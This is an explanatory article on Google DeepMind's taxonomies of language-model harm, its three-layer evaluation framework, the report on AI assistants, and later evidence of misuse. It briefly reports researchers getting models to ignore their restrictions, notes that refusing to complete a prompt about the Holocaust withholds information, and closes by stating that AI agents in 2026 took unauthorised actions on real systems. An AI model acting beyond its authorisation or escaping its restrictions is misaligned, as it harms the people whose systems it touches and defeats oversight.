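# Google DeepMind's taxonomies of AI harm, its three-layer evaluation framework and its report on AI assistants

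## The authors, their main publications and the basic terms

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, based in London. It was called DeepMind until 2023, when Google brought its major AI work together there. Since 2021 a group of its researchers has published work on the harm that AI systems can do to people and society, and on how to test for it. Most of this work appears in three long publications. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) classifies the risks of language models, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., October 2023) proposes a framework for testing AI systems for such risks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., April 2024) examines AI assistants, systems that carry out tasks for their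 users.

### Terms

A language model is a program that learns the statistical patterns in a very large body of text and uses them to predict the next word. It can write a paragraph, translate a sentence or hold a conversation by predicting one word after another.

A harm is damage to people, groups, institutions or the environment. If a commuter slips on an icy step and breaks her wrist, the broken wrist is the harm. Harms need not be physical. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish allocational harms, which occur when resources or opportunities go unfairly to some social groups over others, from representational harms, which include stereotypes and demeaning descriptions. A risk of harm is the possibility that a harm will occur. The icy step would have posed a risk even if nobody had fallen. In their 2021 paper, Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", where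 "anticipated" meant that nobody had yet shown the harm happening in the real world.

A taxonomy is an ordered classification, like the arrangement of products in a supermarket. Shelving tinned fish with other tinned food helps a shopper find a product she has never bought before and lets a manager see what is missing. A different manager might have put all the fish together, whether tinned or fresh. A taxonomy of risks likewise helps people find unfamiliar risks and notice missing ones, and someone has to choose how to group them.

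Evaluation means measuring an AI system's performance or effects and judging the result against a standard. In a driving test, the examiner counts the learner's faults and compares the total with a pass mark. Weidinger and colleagues describe "directed" evaluation similarly. The evaluator picks a target such as a risk of harm, chooses something observable to stand for it, measures that, and decides whether the result is good, fair or safe enough. They also count open-ended probing as evaluation, where the evaluator tries things out to see what goes wrong. They hold that neither kind is neutral, and the driving test isn't either, since someone chose which faults to count and how many are too many.

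The word "sociotechnical" in the title of the 2023 framework describes an approach that studies a technology together with the people and institutions that use it, because both determine what it does. For example, an engineer can confirm that the light at a pedestrian crossing turns red on time, but whether people cross safely also depends on whether drivers stop, whether the police fine those who don't, and whether the signal lasts long enough for someone with a walking stick. The framework therefore tests AI at three layers: the system itself, the people who use it, and society at large.

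### Why a laboratory wanted a list of harms

Work on the 2021 paper began in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021. The methods behind language models go back to speech recognition research in the 1970s, but the models had recently become much larger. Researchers had found that a model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on far more text, could handle many tasks it had not been built for, often with little more than a well-written instruction. Several laboratories invested in this approach, including DeepMind, which built a large model called Gopher with contributions from Weidinger.

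Researchers were divided about the new models. Some groups suggested that they might be a "foundational" technology that would touch many parts of life, a view that Weidinger and colleagues attribute to Bommasani and colleagues (2021). Others had begun to publish warnings. Bender and colleagues (2021), one of the critical papers the taxonomy draws on most often, described the environmental damage from training such models and the exclusion found in ordinary text. The phrase "women doctors", for example, implies that a doctor is normally a man. Abid and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and found that it linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases and "Jewish" with "money" in 5%. Lucy and Bamman (2021) had the same model write stories and found that characters with female-sounding names appeared more often in plots about family and appearance and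 came across as less powerful than male characters.

Findings like these cast doubt on the expectation that the problem would disappear as models improved. A language model's training rewards it for matching human text, including its prejudices, so matching that text more closely does not remove them. DeepMind's researchers accept this, writing that a model can do well by the measure used in its training and still do badly by the measure of social harm.

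They responded by calling for "responsible innovation", a term from Stilgoe and colleagues (2013). It means that developers assess a technology's likely benefits and risks while they develop it, in dialogue with affected communities and the wider public. The 2021 paper's stated aims under this heading were to help organisations that work on language models make responsible decisions, to contribute to public discussion, and to guide research groups in reducing the risks.

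The paper carries out only part of that programme, as its authors partly acknowledge. They did not examine benefits, so they did not claim to offer a full ethical assessment of language models. They collected their risks from academic literature, civil society reports, news stories and their own experience, and left deeper work with outside partners and communities for later. The programme covers how to build language models, and the authors do not judge whether anyone should train them at all. DeepMind was developing its own model and had an obvious interest in a framework that took building for granted.

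DeepMind's interest in ethics was older than the language models. It had already set up a unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society. According to *Safety and Ethics*, an undated page on DeepMind's website, the unit's ethicists and policy researchers work with the company's AI researchers to understand how technical advances will affect society. In TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023), Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, described an internal committee of engineers, ethicists, security specialists and policy staff that meets regularly to review projects. Shane Legg, one of the founders, told the *Guardian*, in an interview summarised by the news site Dagens, that makers of an ordinary widget may not need a moral philosopher, but people who take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (software that matches humans across many intellectual tasks)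 can hardly regard ethics as unimportant. These are the company's own accounts of its motives, and Ibrahim and Legg gave theirs after the 2021 paper came out.

### Three publications and their questions

In 2021 the authors listed 21 risks of harm that operating a language model might pose, grouped them into six areas, and described how harm could come about in each area. They called the list a starting point and expected it to miss risks that would become apparent only over time. A shorter, peer-reviewed version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, appeared in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

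By October 2023, chatbots had reached the general public, and generative AI (systems that produce new text, images, audio or video) was spreading into medicine, news and companionship. Several research groups had published lists of risks. For Weidinger and colleagues, the open question was how to tell whether a particular system was safe with respect to those risks. Developers already ran tests, but each company ran different ones, so the results were hard to compare and important risks could be missed. The paper by Weidinger and colleagues presents the three-layer framework and a survey of the tests that existed at the time, which they released as a public repository. In 2024 the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society published a shorter version, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, with Maribeth Rauh as first author.

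In their April 2024 report, Gabriel and colleagues define an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with that user's expectations. They date the earliest examples to the second half of 2023 and name Microsoft's Copilot and Google's own Gemini models among them. They ask what ethical and social problems would follow if such assistants became part of daily life, and what it would take for the assistants to be beneficial. The report's 20 chapters cover subjects from privacy and trust to economic impact. They call their method ethical foresight. Because such products barely existed, most of their conclusions about assistants are arguments and forecasts, which later studies could confirm or overturn.

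Twenty-three people wrote the 2021 paper, 13 the 2023 paper and 57 the 2024 report. Six people worked on all three: Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel, William Isaac, Maribeth Rauh, Lisa Anne Hendricks and Conor Griffin. Everyone who wrote the first two papers listed DeepMind as an affiliation. Five of the 2024 report's authors had no Google affiliation, including the philosopher Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh.

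### The people

Gabriel is a political philosopher. He is affiliated with MINT, a research lab for the philosophy of AI. According to MINT's *Iason Gabriel*, he took his doctorate at Oxford, taught there, and worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan. He joined DeepMind in 2017, according to Dagens, and MINT lists him as a staff research scientist in DeepMind's Ethics Research Team. Gabriel first asks who has the right to choose a machine's values when people disagree about what is good, and then how to build those values in. The first question, which belongs to political philosophy, became central to the 2024 report.

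Before joining DeepMind, Weidinger worked on technology policy at techUK, a British trade association, and then studied human learning at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, according to The Gradient Podcast. When the podcast interviewed her, she was a senior research scientist at DeepMind and was also writing a doctorate at Cambridge in the philosophy of science, on ways of measuring the ethics of AI systems, which is close to the subject of the 2023 paper. Her publication list, Weidinger, in *Selected Research*, includes contributions to the DeepMind models Gopher, Sparrow and Gemini. Her present post is uncertain. One of her web pages, *Evaluating AI systems for Ethics & Safety*, still gave a DeepMind email address in March 2026, while another, *Laura Weidinger*, gave a private address and no employer in May.

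Isaac has a doctorate in political science from Michigan State University and a master's degree in public policy. Before DeepMind he was a research consultant for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), whose statistical work has served truth commissions and international criminal tribunals. In March, HRDAG (2021) announced that he was joining its advisory board and described him as a senior research scientist on DeepMind's Ethics and Society team with a focus on fairness and governance. He stayed on the board until 2025, according to HRDAG's *William Isaac*. Dagens now gives his title at DeepMind as director of responsibility.

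Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, is a philosopher who completed her doctorate at Toronto that year. In her profile, *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*, she lists an assistant professorship at Carnegie Mellon University and a research post at Google DeepMind. According to Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning organisation, Verena Rieser, a co-author in 2023 and 2024, has worked for more than two decades on computer systems that converse and generate text, and founded a team at Google DeepMind that works on making models safe and usable for diverse communities. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2024 report, was a professor at Yale who studied peace between great powers. He is now Google DeepMind's Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, according to Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*.

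### Harms and intended goals

Much AI safety research asks whether a system pursues the goals its designers intended, whereas this group studies the harm that systems do. Weidinger and colleagues retell a case that shows the difference. Amazon tried to build a program that ranked job applicants by their CVs. The program learned from the company's history of favouring men and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers corrected for such terms, but the program went on favouring men, and Amazon gave up the project. Someone who studies intended goals would ask whether the designers ever wanted a program that favoured people who resembled past hires, and how to specify the aim better. Someone who studies harm would ask which applicants lost out, even if the managers were happy with the rankings. A system can also fail its designers without harming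 anyone, as when a robot ignores its instructions in an empty laboratory. DeepMind's website presents the two as separate lines of work, with "technical safety" covering how to specify what a system should do and make it do so reliably, and "Ethics & Society" covering wider impacts. The 2021 taxonomy keeps to the second and leaves out any risk that depends on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The division was never strict, since Zac Kenton co-wrote the taxonomy, which cites his work as part of the AI safety literature. It became looser still in 2024, when the report on assistants covered safety and "value alignment", the matching of a system's behaviour to human values, alongside privacy and inequality.

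## The 2021 taxonomy of harms from language models and its revisions

Weidinger and colleagues drew on academic literature ranging from AI safety and linguistics to race and gender studies for their taxonomy. According to the shorter conference version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind researchers from several disciplines first held workshops to try to foresee what could go wrong. They then searched the literature to understand each risk better and find any they had missed, and grouped the results by theme.

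This method can miss a harm that nobody at DeepMind thought of and nobody had written about. The paper acknowledges a similar limit for stereotypes, which differ from place to place and change over time. A research team may learn of some stereotypes only through fieldwork or from the people harmed by them.

### Labels and invented dialogues

Eleven of the 21 risks were labelled "observed" and ten "anticipated". Observed risks were well-documented problems for which developers needed a remedy and a way to test models against a standard of acceptability. Anticipated risks needed more study to find out how likely they were and in what circumstances.

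The labels do not always match the evidence beside them. The risk that a model will lead users to commit unethical or illegal acts is labelled "observed" because GPT-3 did barely better than chance in tests of matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of behaviour. Nobody in those tests did anything wrong on a model's advice, so "observed" sometimes meant only that researchers had seen a model fail. Disinformation is labelled "anticipated", although a college student had already published a blog post written by GPT-3 that reached first place on Hacker News, a site where readers vote on links, and few readers noticed that a model had written it.

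For most risks, Weidinger and colleagues also wrote a short imaginary exchange between a user and a model. In one, a user asks how to stop fighting with their wife, and the model cites a made-up study in which "physical escalation" helped 65% of couples. The exchanges illustrate the risks but are not evidence that any model has given such answers. The exception is a real output recorded by Abid and colleagues, in which GPT-3 completed a sentence about two Muslims by describing a shooting. The area on jobs and the environment has no dialogues, because a short exchange cannot easily show a rise in inequality or carbon emissions.

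### The six areas

The table lists all 21 risks. For each area, it includes one example and the cause that Weidinger and colleagues give. An (A) marks the anticipated risks.

| Area | Risks | Example | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and social groups | A user asks what a family is, and the model describes a married man and woman with children. The answer leaves out single parents, same-sex couples and couples without children. | The model accurately reflects human language, including the unjust and abusive language in its training text. |
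| II. Information hazards | Leaking private information; correctly inferring private information (A); leaking or correctly inferring other sensitive information (A) | A user asks about NASA's biggest security weakness, and the model works out the true, classified answer from a large number of documents. | The model produces private or dangerous information that its training text contains or that someone could infer from it. |
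| III. Misinformation harms | Spreading false or misleading information; causing material harm through bad information, for example in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | The model tells a traveller that people in the UK drive on the right. A driver who believes this could cause a crash. | The model gives a high probability to text that is false, misleading, nonsensical or of poor quality. |
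| IV. Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation (A); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (A); code for cyber attacks or weapons (A); illegitimate surveillance and censorship (A) | A censor gives the model a collection of texts and asks it to flag anything that criticises the government. | People deliberately use the model to cause harm. |
| V. Human-computer interaction harms | Overreliance or unsafe use when people treat the system as human (A); exploiting users' trust to obtain private information or manipulate them (A); stereotypes in the system's apparent gender or ethnicity | An assistant called Jannine answers a man's request for a dinner reservation by telling him that his wish is her command, which links serving others with being a woman. | The application engages its user in conversation. |
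| VI. Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental harm from operating the models; greater inequality and worse jobs (A); damage to creative industries (A); unequal access to the benefits | A model writes stories close enough to a novelist's to take her readers, but different enough to avoid breaching her copyright. | Widely used products built on language models benefit some groups much more than others. |

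The causes fit some risks better than others. In another of the dialogues, a model explains in English that dolphins are mammals, but when asked the same question in Czech, it replies that it does not know. This belongs to area I, yet the model fails because it has had too little Czech to learn from, not because it reflects anything unjust in its Czech training text. The cause given for area VI likewise has little to do with the electricity and cooling water that a data centre uses.

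The areas also classify risks by different criteria. Areas I to III group them mainly by what is wrong with the model's text, area IV by what the user intends, area V by the form of the interaction, and area VI by effects on the economy and the environment. One incident can therefore belong to several areas.

Some harms are visible only across many answers. A single fantasy story with a male villain is not a problem, but if a model writes a thousand fantasy stories and the villain is never a woman, it is stereotyping.

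The main cause of the harms in area III is that training teaches a model which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence can be false. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a model trained on two true sentences, that Leila owns a car and that Max owns a cat. It may well rate the false sentence "Leila owns a cat" as likely because it follows the same pattern, so removing every falsehood from the training text would not solve the problem. The truth of a sentence can also depend on when somebody says it, as with "Obama is president", and the training text may not record the date.

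In area IV, malicious uses, the same output can be harmless or criminal. A comedian and a fraudster could both ask for an email in the voice of a famous journalist and get the same reply. Scammers can already send millions of emails for very little money. They spend more when a victim replies and a person has to take over the conversation, and the 2021 paper predicted that language models would cut that cost.

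In area VI, the authors cite projections by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that by 2029 there would be fewer customer service workers but more translators, despite better translation software. They consider widespread unemployment relatively unlikely in the short to medium term. They worry more that few of the new jobs would be well paid and many would be badly paid, such as checking a model's output for errors. They also note that running models may use more energy than training them. Nvidia, which makes the chips, had estimated that 80 to 90% of machine-learning computing goes into running finished models.

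### Point of origin

Weidinger and colleagues also trace each kind of risk to its "point of origin", the stage at which it arises. The origins they discuss include the choice of training data, the model's robustness against leaking information from that data, the way it learns, the computing power it needs, how people use it, and access to the products that developers build on it. A risk's origin suggests where to intervene, but they warn that it is an imperfect guide, because there may be several remedies and one at a later stage may be easier to carry out.

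Their main example is private data. Suppose someone posts a woman's home address on a forum without her permission. A developer trains a language model on millions of web pages, including the forum, and the model memorises the address. It later gives the address to a stranger who asks where she lives. The risk arose when the address entered the training data, so the obvious remedy is to delete it before training.

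Deletion is difficult at this scale because nobody can read all the text, and a program that removed every address would also remove those of hospitals and restaurants. Weidinger and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues (2020) for the view that cleaning may be impractical when developers take their data from the open web. A person may also agree to publish something and withdraw consent after the model has learned from it.

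Later stages offer other remedies. During training, developers can use differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much anyone can infer about a single person from the finished model. Weidinger and colleagues reported that, by 2022, researchers had managed this only when adapting small models, and nobody had shown that it would work for training a large one from scratch on web text. After training, the developer can restrict who uses the model and for what, or filter its answers. A filter that blocks home addresses leaves the woman's address inside the model, but it may be the only remedy available once training is over. Weidinger and colleagues recommend using several remedies in parallel.

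Leaks of this kind had already happened. Carlini and colleagues (2021) estimated that at least 0.1% of the text samples they drew from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, were word-for-word copies of its training text. Some contained personal details, which the model revealed without being tricked. The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, and its maker, ScatterLab, faced a class-action lawsuit.

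A model can also violate someone's privacy without having any private data about him. It might infer a man's religion from the way he writes, using patterns it learned from other people. To him this may feel just like a leak, but with no private data to delete, the developer would have to stop the model from making that kind of inference. Weidinger and colleagues list leaking and inferring private information as separate risks because their causes and remedies differ.

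### When reducing one harm increases another

A toxicity filter is a program that scores text for abuse and blocks whatever scores too high. Developers can apply it to the training text, or to the model's answers before users see them. According to the research that Weidinger and colleagues review, these filters wrongly flag harmless text more often when it comes from marginalised groups, especially when it is in African American English.

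Suppose a filter wrongly deletes 2% of harmless posts in standard American English and 10% of harmless posts in African American English. The training text now contains proportionately less African American English, so the model learns it less well and gives worse answers to people who write that way, although the developer may have added the filter partly to protect them from abuse. The figures are invented, but the taxonomy cites two studies of the effect, by Welbl and colleagues (2021) and Xu and colleagues (2021). Five of the taxonomy's authors worked on the first study.

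Area I includes both toxic language and worse performance for some groups. If a developer combined the results for that area into one score, the score could improve while the model got worse for the people the area is largely about.

Refusals can also do harm. If a model returns nothing when a user writes "the Holocaust was" but completes "the Cultural Revolution was", it avoids the risk of hate speech but gives the user no information about the Holocaust. This matters more if people come to use such models as encyclopaedias.

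Other remedies create similar conflicts:

- Checking a model for stereotypes may require more data about minorities, at a cost to their privacy.
- Telling a scammer from a novelist may require knowing more about the user than the user would like.
- Making training more efficient can lead developers to train larger models, so that total energy use stays the same or rises.

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that developers should plan their remedies together, since some remedies, such as careful filtering of the training data, reduce several risks at once. But a biased filter can also do harm, so the benefit depends on whose text it wrongly removes. They do not say how much worse performance for one group is acceptable to reduce abuse overall, and leave such thresholds to further research and the wider public.

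### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

Four of the six areas kept their names in 2022, and two did so in 2023, apart from a change from "uses" to "use".

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Representation and toxicity harms |
| Information hazards | Information hazards | Information and safety harms |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation harms | Misinformation harms |
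| Malicious uses | Malicious uses | Malicious use |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction harms | Human autonomy and integrity harms |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harms |

The 2022 revision replaced the invented dialogues and the discussion of point of origin with a summary of the evidence and possible remedies for each observed risk. The abstract still mentions 21 risks, but the headings list 20. Weidinger and colleagues merged the risk of leading users to unethical acts into the one about material harm, and split the risk of exploiting trust into two, one about obtaining private information and the other about manipulation.

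The 2022 version also organises the information hazards more consistently. The 2021 version separated leaks from inferences when the information was private, on the grounds that the remedies differ, but put both into a single entry when the information was sensitive in some other way, such as a military secret. The 2022 version has one entry for all leaks and another for all inferences. A coding assistant that gives out someone's working passkey now falls under leaks. Researchers had found Copilot, a programming tool based on GPT-3, doing this.

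In the 2022 version, disinformation moved from anticipated to observed, and unequal access to the benefits moved from observed to anticipated. A change of definition may explain both moves. In 2021 a risk was anticipated if researchers still had to show it occurring in the real world. In 2022 a risk was observed if researchers had found evidence of it in language models. Tests had shown that people could not tell a model's fake news from fake news written by humans, which met the 2022 definition even if no propagandist had used a model. Unequal access to technology was well known, but less so for language models in particular. The 2022 version did not apply its definition strictly, since it kept stereotyped assistants on the observed list although the evidence came largely from voice assistants and similar products. The 2021 version had noted that most of these did not yet rely on language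 models.

The 2021 paper suggested that models promote exclusionary norms partly because the software around them is often set to pick the most probable next word every time. If a model rated one description of a family at 55% and another at 45%, users would only ever see the first. The 2022 paper leaves this argument out of its section on exclusionary norms, and notes in an appendix that always choosing the most probable word often works poorly and that methods with some variation do better.

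For the 2023 paper, Weidinger and colleagues instead needed a list of harms for sorting existing safety tests, so they merged several published taxonomies and did not present the result as a new contribution. They extended the taxonomy from text to images, audio and video, and replaced the terms "observed" and "anticipated" with "established" and "emerging".

They wrote that none of the broad areas was new, but a harm can take a different form outside text. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless under a picture of a skunk and abusive under a picture of a group of people, so a test that checks words and pictures separately would miss the abuse. Making a picture also requires choices that a writer can avoid. A model can write about a wedding without mentioning anyone's religion or clothes, but to draw one it has to decide what the guests wear.

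The largest change was to area V. In 2021 it covered harms from conversation with a machine. In 2023 it covers systems that compromise people's agency or get around meaningful human control, whether or not they converse. The example given in 2023 is still a conversational system, which becomes a person's trusted partner and uses the relationship to nudge them into unsafe behaviour. But the new definition could also cover a stream of generated videos that manipulates its viewers. A product with a submissive female persona belonged to area V in 2021 because it speaks, but it now fits better under representation, which includes misrepresenting social groups.

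The socioeconomic area gained an example about the workers who label data for AI systems, often without fair pay. The 2021 taxonomy had deliberately left this out because it covered only the risks of operating a language model, and labeling is mostly part of building one.

### Cases that belong to several areas

In a hypothetical case, a woman has talked to a chatbot every evening for months and thinks of it as a friend. One morning she has a sudden headache, feels faint and sees double. The chatbot tells her that she is probably just hungover, as in one of the 2021 dialogues. Her symptoms are those of an aneurysm, a dangerous weakness in a blood vessel, and she needs an ambulance. She believes the chatbot and goes back to bed.

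Area III covers the false answer, and area V covers her trust in it. She could have trusted the chatbot even if she knew it wasn't human. Weidinger and colleagues cite Kim and Sundar (2012), who found that people respond socially to human-like chatbots even when they know they are talking to a machine. She was harmed because the answer was false and she trusted it. If she had doubted the answer, she might have called a doctor, and if it had been right, her trust would have helped her.

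The overlap matters because work on one risk can affect the other. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, since people will rely on it more. In an invented example, each model answers 1,000 medical questions. The worse model gives 500 wrong answers, but its users have learned to doubt it and act on only 1% of them, so five people follow bad advice. The better model gives ten wrong answers and its users act on 90% of them, so nine people do. If they acted on only 40%, the number would fall to four, making the better model safer. The real answer depends on how quickly trust grows as accuracy improves, which a team working only on accuracy would not find out.

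The overlap also affects the count of existing tests in each harm area, which the researchers made in 2023 to see which areas had too few. A test of whether friendly chatbots make patients more likely to accept wrong answers could go under misinformation or human autonomy, and the choice would change how well covered each area appears.

The 2021 taxonomy also classifies harmful answers differently depending on whether they are true. Medical practitioners testing a chatbot based on GPT-3 asked it whether an imaginary patient should kill themselves, and it replied that it thought they should. The taxonomy lists this under area III, misinformation. If the patient had asked for a reliable method and received a truthful answer, it would fall under area II, information hazards. Both patients are in the same danger, and the chatbot should direct both to a helpline.

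The boundary between the two areas is hard to apply because the advice to die is not a factual claim. Weidinger and colleagues widen area III to include "poor" information as well as false information, but they also describe the answer about suicide methods as poor, though correct. The unclear boundary matters little for the remedy but more for testing, because a developer who checked for misinformation by asking factual questions and marking the answers would find neither problem.

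In the last case, an employer feeds job applicants' social media posts into a language model and asks which of them are gay. The model names a man who is not, and the employer rejects him. He suffers discrimination (area I) because of a claim about his private life (area II) that is false (area III), and the employer uses the model this way deliberately (area IV).

The 2021 list calls the privacy risk "correctly inferring private information", which seems to exclude a man who is refused a job because a model wrongly guessed his sexuality. Yet in the same passage Weidinger and colleagues write that people whom a system misclassifies can also face discrimination, and in 2022 they added that a false inference can do harm if others believe it. They kept the word "correctly" in the heading. A developer who took it literally might count how often the model guesses right and treat a fall in that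 number as progress. A model that guessed at random would then look safe, even though the man would still not get the job. Weidinger and colleagues propose a better remedy, which is to prevent models from making certain kinds of inference at all. A model that refused to guess applicants' sexuality would protect this man as well as applicants it would have classified correctly.

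## What the taxonomy anticipated and what it left out

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues marked ten risks as "anticipated", which was a kind of forecast. They hoped the taxonomy would help people foresee problems and deal with them before they occurred. Enough time has passed to compare part of that forecast with events, and members of the group made a first comparison in 2024.

### The 2024 study of reported misuse

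*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looked at how people had misused generative AI in practice. The six researchers, including Gabriel and Isaac, worked at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google. They defined misuse as deliberately using generative AI in ways that may lead to harm, or attacking the AI system itself. This excludes accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice that nobody intended. The study therefore provides a check on area IV of the taxonomy, malicious uses, and parts of the other areas, but it has little bearing on most of area III, misinformation.

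The researchers took their first categories from earlier research, then collected media reports from January 2023 to March 2024. They used a proprietary tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites for possible abuses, and also searched by keyword. Removing duplicates and irrelevant reports left 191 cases. Two researchers independently read each report and noted the tactics in it, then settled disagreements by discussion. Where they could, they also recorded the perpetrator, the target and the apparent motive, though they call their reading of motives an "educated guess". They revised the categories as they read, so the good fit with these cases does not show that the categories would fit new ones.

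The table gives the six most common goals.

| Goal | Tactics counted | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping public opinion | 66 | 26.5% | A fake clip of Vladimir Putin declaring martial law |
| Making money | 51 | 20.5% | Low-quality books produced in bulk for sale on Amazon |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% | A video call with imitations of the victim's colleagues |
| Research and testing | 37 | 14.9% | Researchers getting a model to ignore its restrictions |
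| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% | Fake nude images of high school students |
| Spreading a message or brand | 9 | 3.6% | Recordings in the voices of dead school-shooting victims, calling for gun control |

Marchal and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of reported cases, but their table counts 249 tactics across the 191 cases. A case in which a fraudster cloned a voice and also ran fake accounts would count twice.

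Nearly nine in ten of the documented cases used the systems' ordinary capabilities, such as imitating a voice, and most required little technical skill. Attacks on the systems themselves accounted for 30 of the 249 tactics, and researchers looking for weaknesses carried out 28 of those. The other two were a tool that lets artists invisibly alter their pictures to damage any model trained on them, and a chatbot modified to remove its restrictions.

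*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found that unreliable outputs and biases were the most common. It notes that academic papers on AI security often concentrate on attacks against models instead. Unreliable outputs and biases were already classed as "observed" risks in 2021.

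Media reports are a biased sample. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that covert operations and less noticeable harms may be missing, and that fakes of real people may attract more press attention. Journalists can find a forged clip of a politician because it is meant to be seen publicly, but the victim of a successful scam may be too embarrassed to tell anyone. The counts are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens but poor evidence that one kind is more common than another. They also cannot be used to calculate a rate of misuse, because nobody knows how many harmless uses there were.

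### Five anticipated risks

Fraud is the anticipated risk with the strongest later evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people have already used AI-generated content to deceive and defraud. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026) collected 1,126 real incidents involving generative AI from news reports, incident databases and regulators, and found that impersonation and fraud was one of the three largest categories.

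The crimes differ from the ones in the 2021 paper, however. Weidinger and colleagues imagined an email from a supposed relative about a birthday present, and a model that learned someone's writing style from old chats. In the most expensive case that Marchal and colleagues describe, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were imitations of colleagues. According to *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), criminals running this kind of scam begin with a deceptive message, then stage a group call using publicly available video and voice recordings. Once the victim accepts the meeting as real, the criminals switch to the routine of instructions, approvals and transfers. The harm is therefore well documented, but a staged call with one company is not evidence of the cheap automated conversations that the 2021 paper predicted.

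The 2022 taxonomy had already moved disinformation to its list of observed risks because of laboratory tests, and there is now evidence from real campaigns. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. Weidinger and colleagues thought the greatest danger might be false majorities, in which invented people make a view look popular. Marchal and colleagues recorded 12 uses of fake personas to influence opinion, and they give the example of a network of fake accounts that defended the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit. These reports show what people made and sent, but persuasion experiments are needed to find out whether such material changes minds or votes.

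A related prediction, that false content would make people distrust true content, also has some support. Marchal and colleagues mention prominent people who dismissed unwelcome evidence by claiming that AI had made it. *The Generative AI Paradox* predicts that institutions will become suspicious of documents by default, and it cites reports from 2025 of a rise in expense claims with AI-generated receipts.

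The evidence on cyber attacks is harder to interpret. In 2021 a person still had to correct a model's code before it would run properly, and Weidinger and colleagues expected that need to shrink. Only three of the 249 tactics in the 2024 study served a cyber attack. That figure is out of date, since models have become much better at writing code, and it was probably too low even then, because a company that finds malicious software on its computers cannot easily tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cybersecurity among the fields that AI is already affecting, so the risk is no longer hypothetical. However, a count of incidents cannot show how many attacks would have failed without a model's help.

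Illegitimate surveillance and censorship does not appear among the goals that Marchal and colleagues recorded. This is only weak evidence that it was not happening, because a government that uses a language model to find critics in a mass of private messages has good reason to keep quiet, and its targets may never learn how it found them. Surveillance with other kinds of AI is better documented. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites a news report that police searches on Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, doubled in 2023. But the 2021 paper did not cover facial recognition, and police searches are not necessarily illegitimate, so on this evidence the risk is still anticipated rather than observed.

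Misuse reports help least with damage to creative work. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues predicted legal imitations that would take an author's readers. In one report in the 2024 study, a man who had written a book on a rare subject found a ChatGPT replica of it on Amazon. Others describe AI-generated travel guides. So substitutes exist, but the predicted harm was a loss of income for writers and artists, and only sales or earnings figures could show that. A publisher who legally fills a catalogue with imitations might also do more damage than a pirate, but would be unlikely to appear in a study of misuse. Weidinger and colleagues added that cheap substitutes could benefit the public by widening access to educational and creative material, which makes the net effect even harder to measure.

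### What the paper excluded

Weidinger and colleagues listed their exclusions near the start of the 2021 paper:

- harms from training a model, including the working conditions of people who label data, the supply chains for hardware, and most of the energy used in training
- risks from models that combine language with images or robotics
- risks that depend on one specific application
- risks from capabilities several years away, or several "step changes" beyond the models of the time
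- risks from superintelligence.

The taxonomy's exclusion of images has proved its most serious omission. In their 2024 study, Marchal and colleagues counted 258 links between misuse tactics and media, and 180 of them (70%) were to images, audio or video rather than text. For impersonation, 53 of the 56 links were to these media. The 2021 paper had foreseen impersonation for fraud, and a reader could easily have extended that entry from emails to voices. But none of its 21 risks describes fake sexual images. These appeared in most of the harassment cases in the 2024 study, and all the victims in those cases were women or girls. Weidinger and colleagues had warned that models combining several media would need their own assessment, and they extended the taxonomy in 2023, but by then image generators were already available to the public.

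The taxonomy excluded capabilities described as "several years" away, and five years later some of them have arrived. In 2026, AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, took unauthorised actions on real computer systems.

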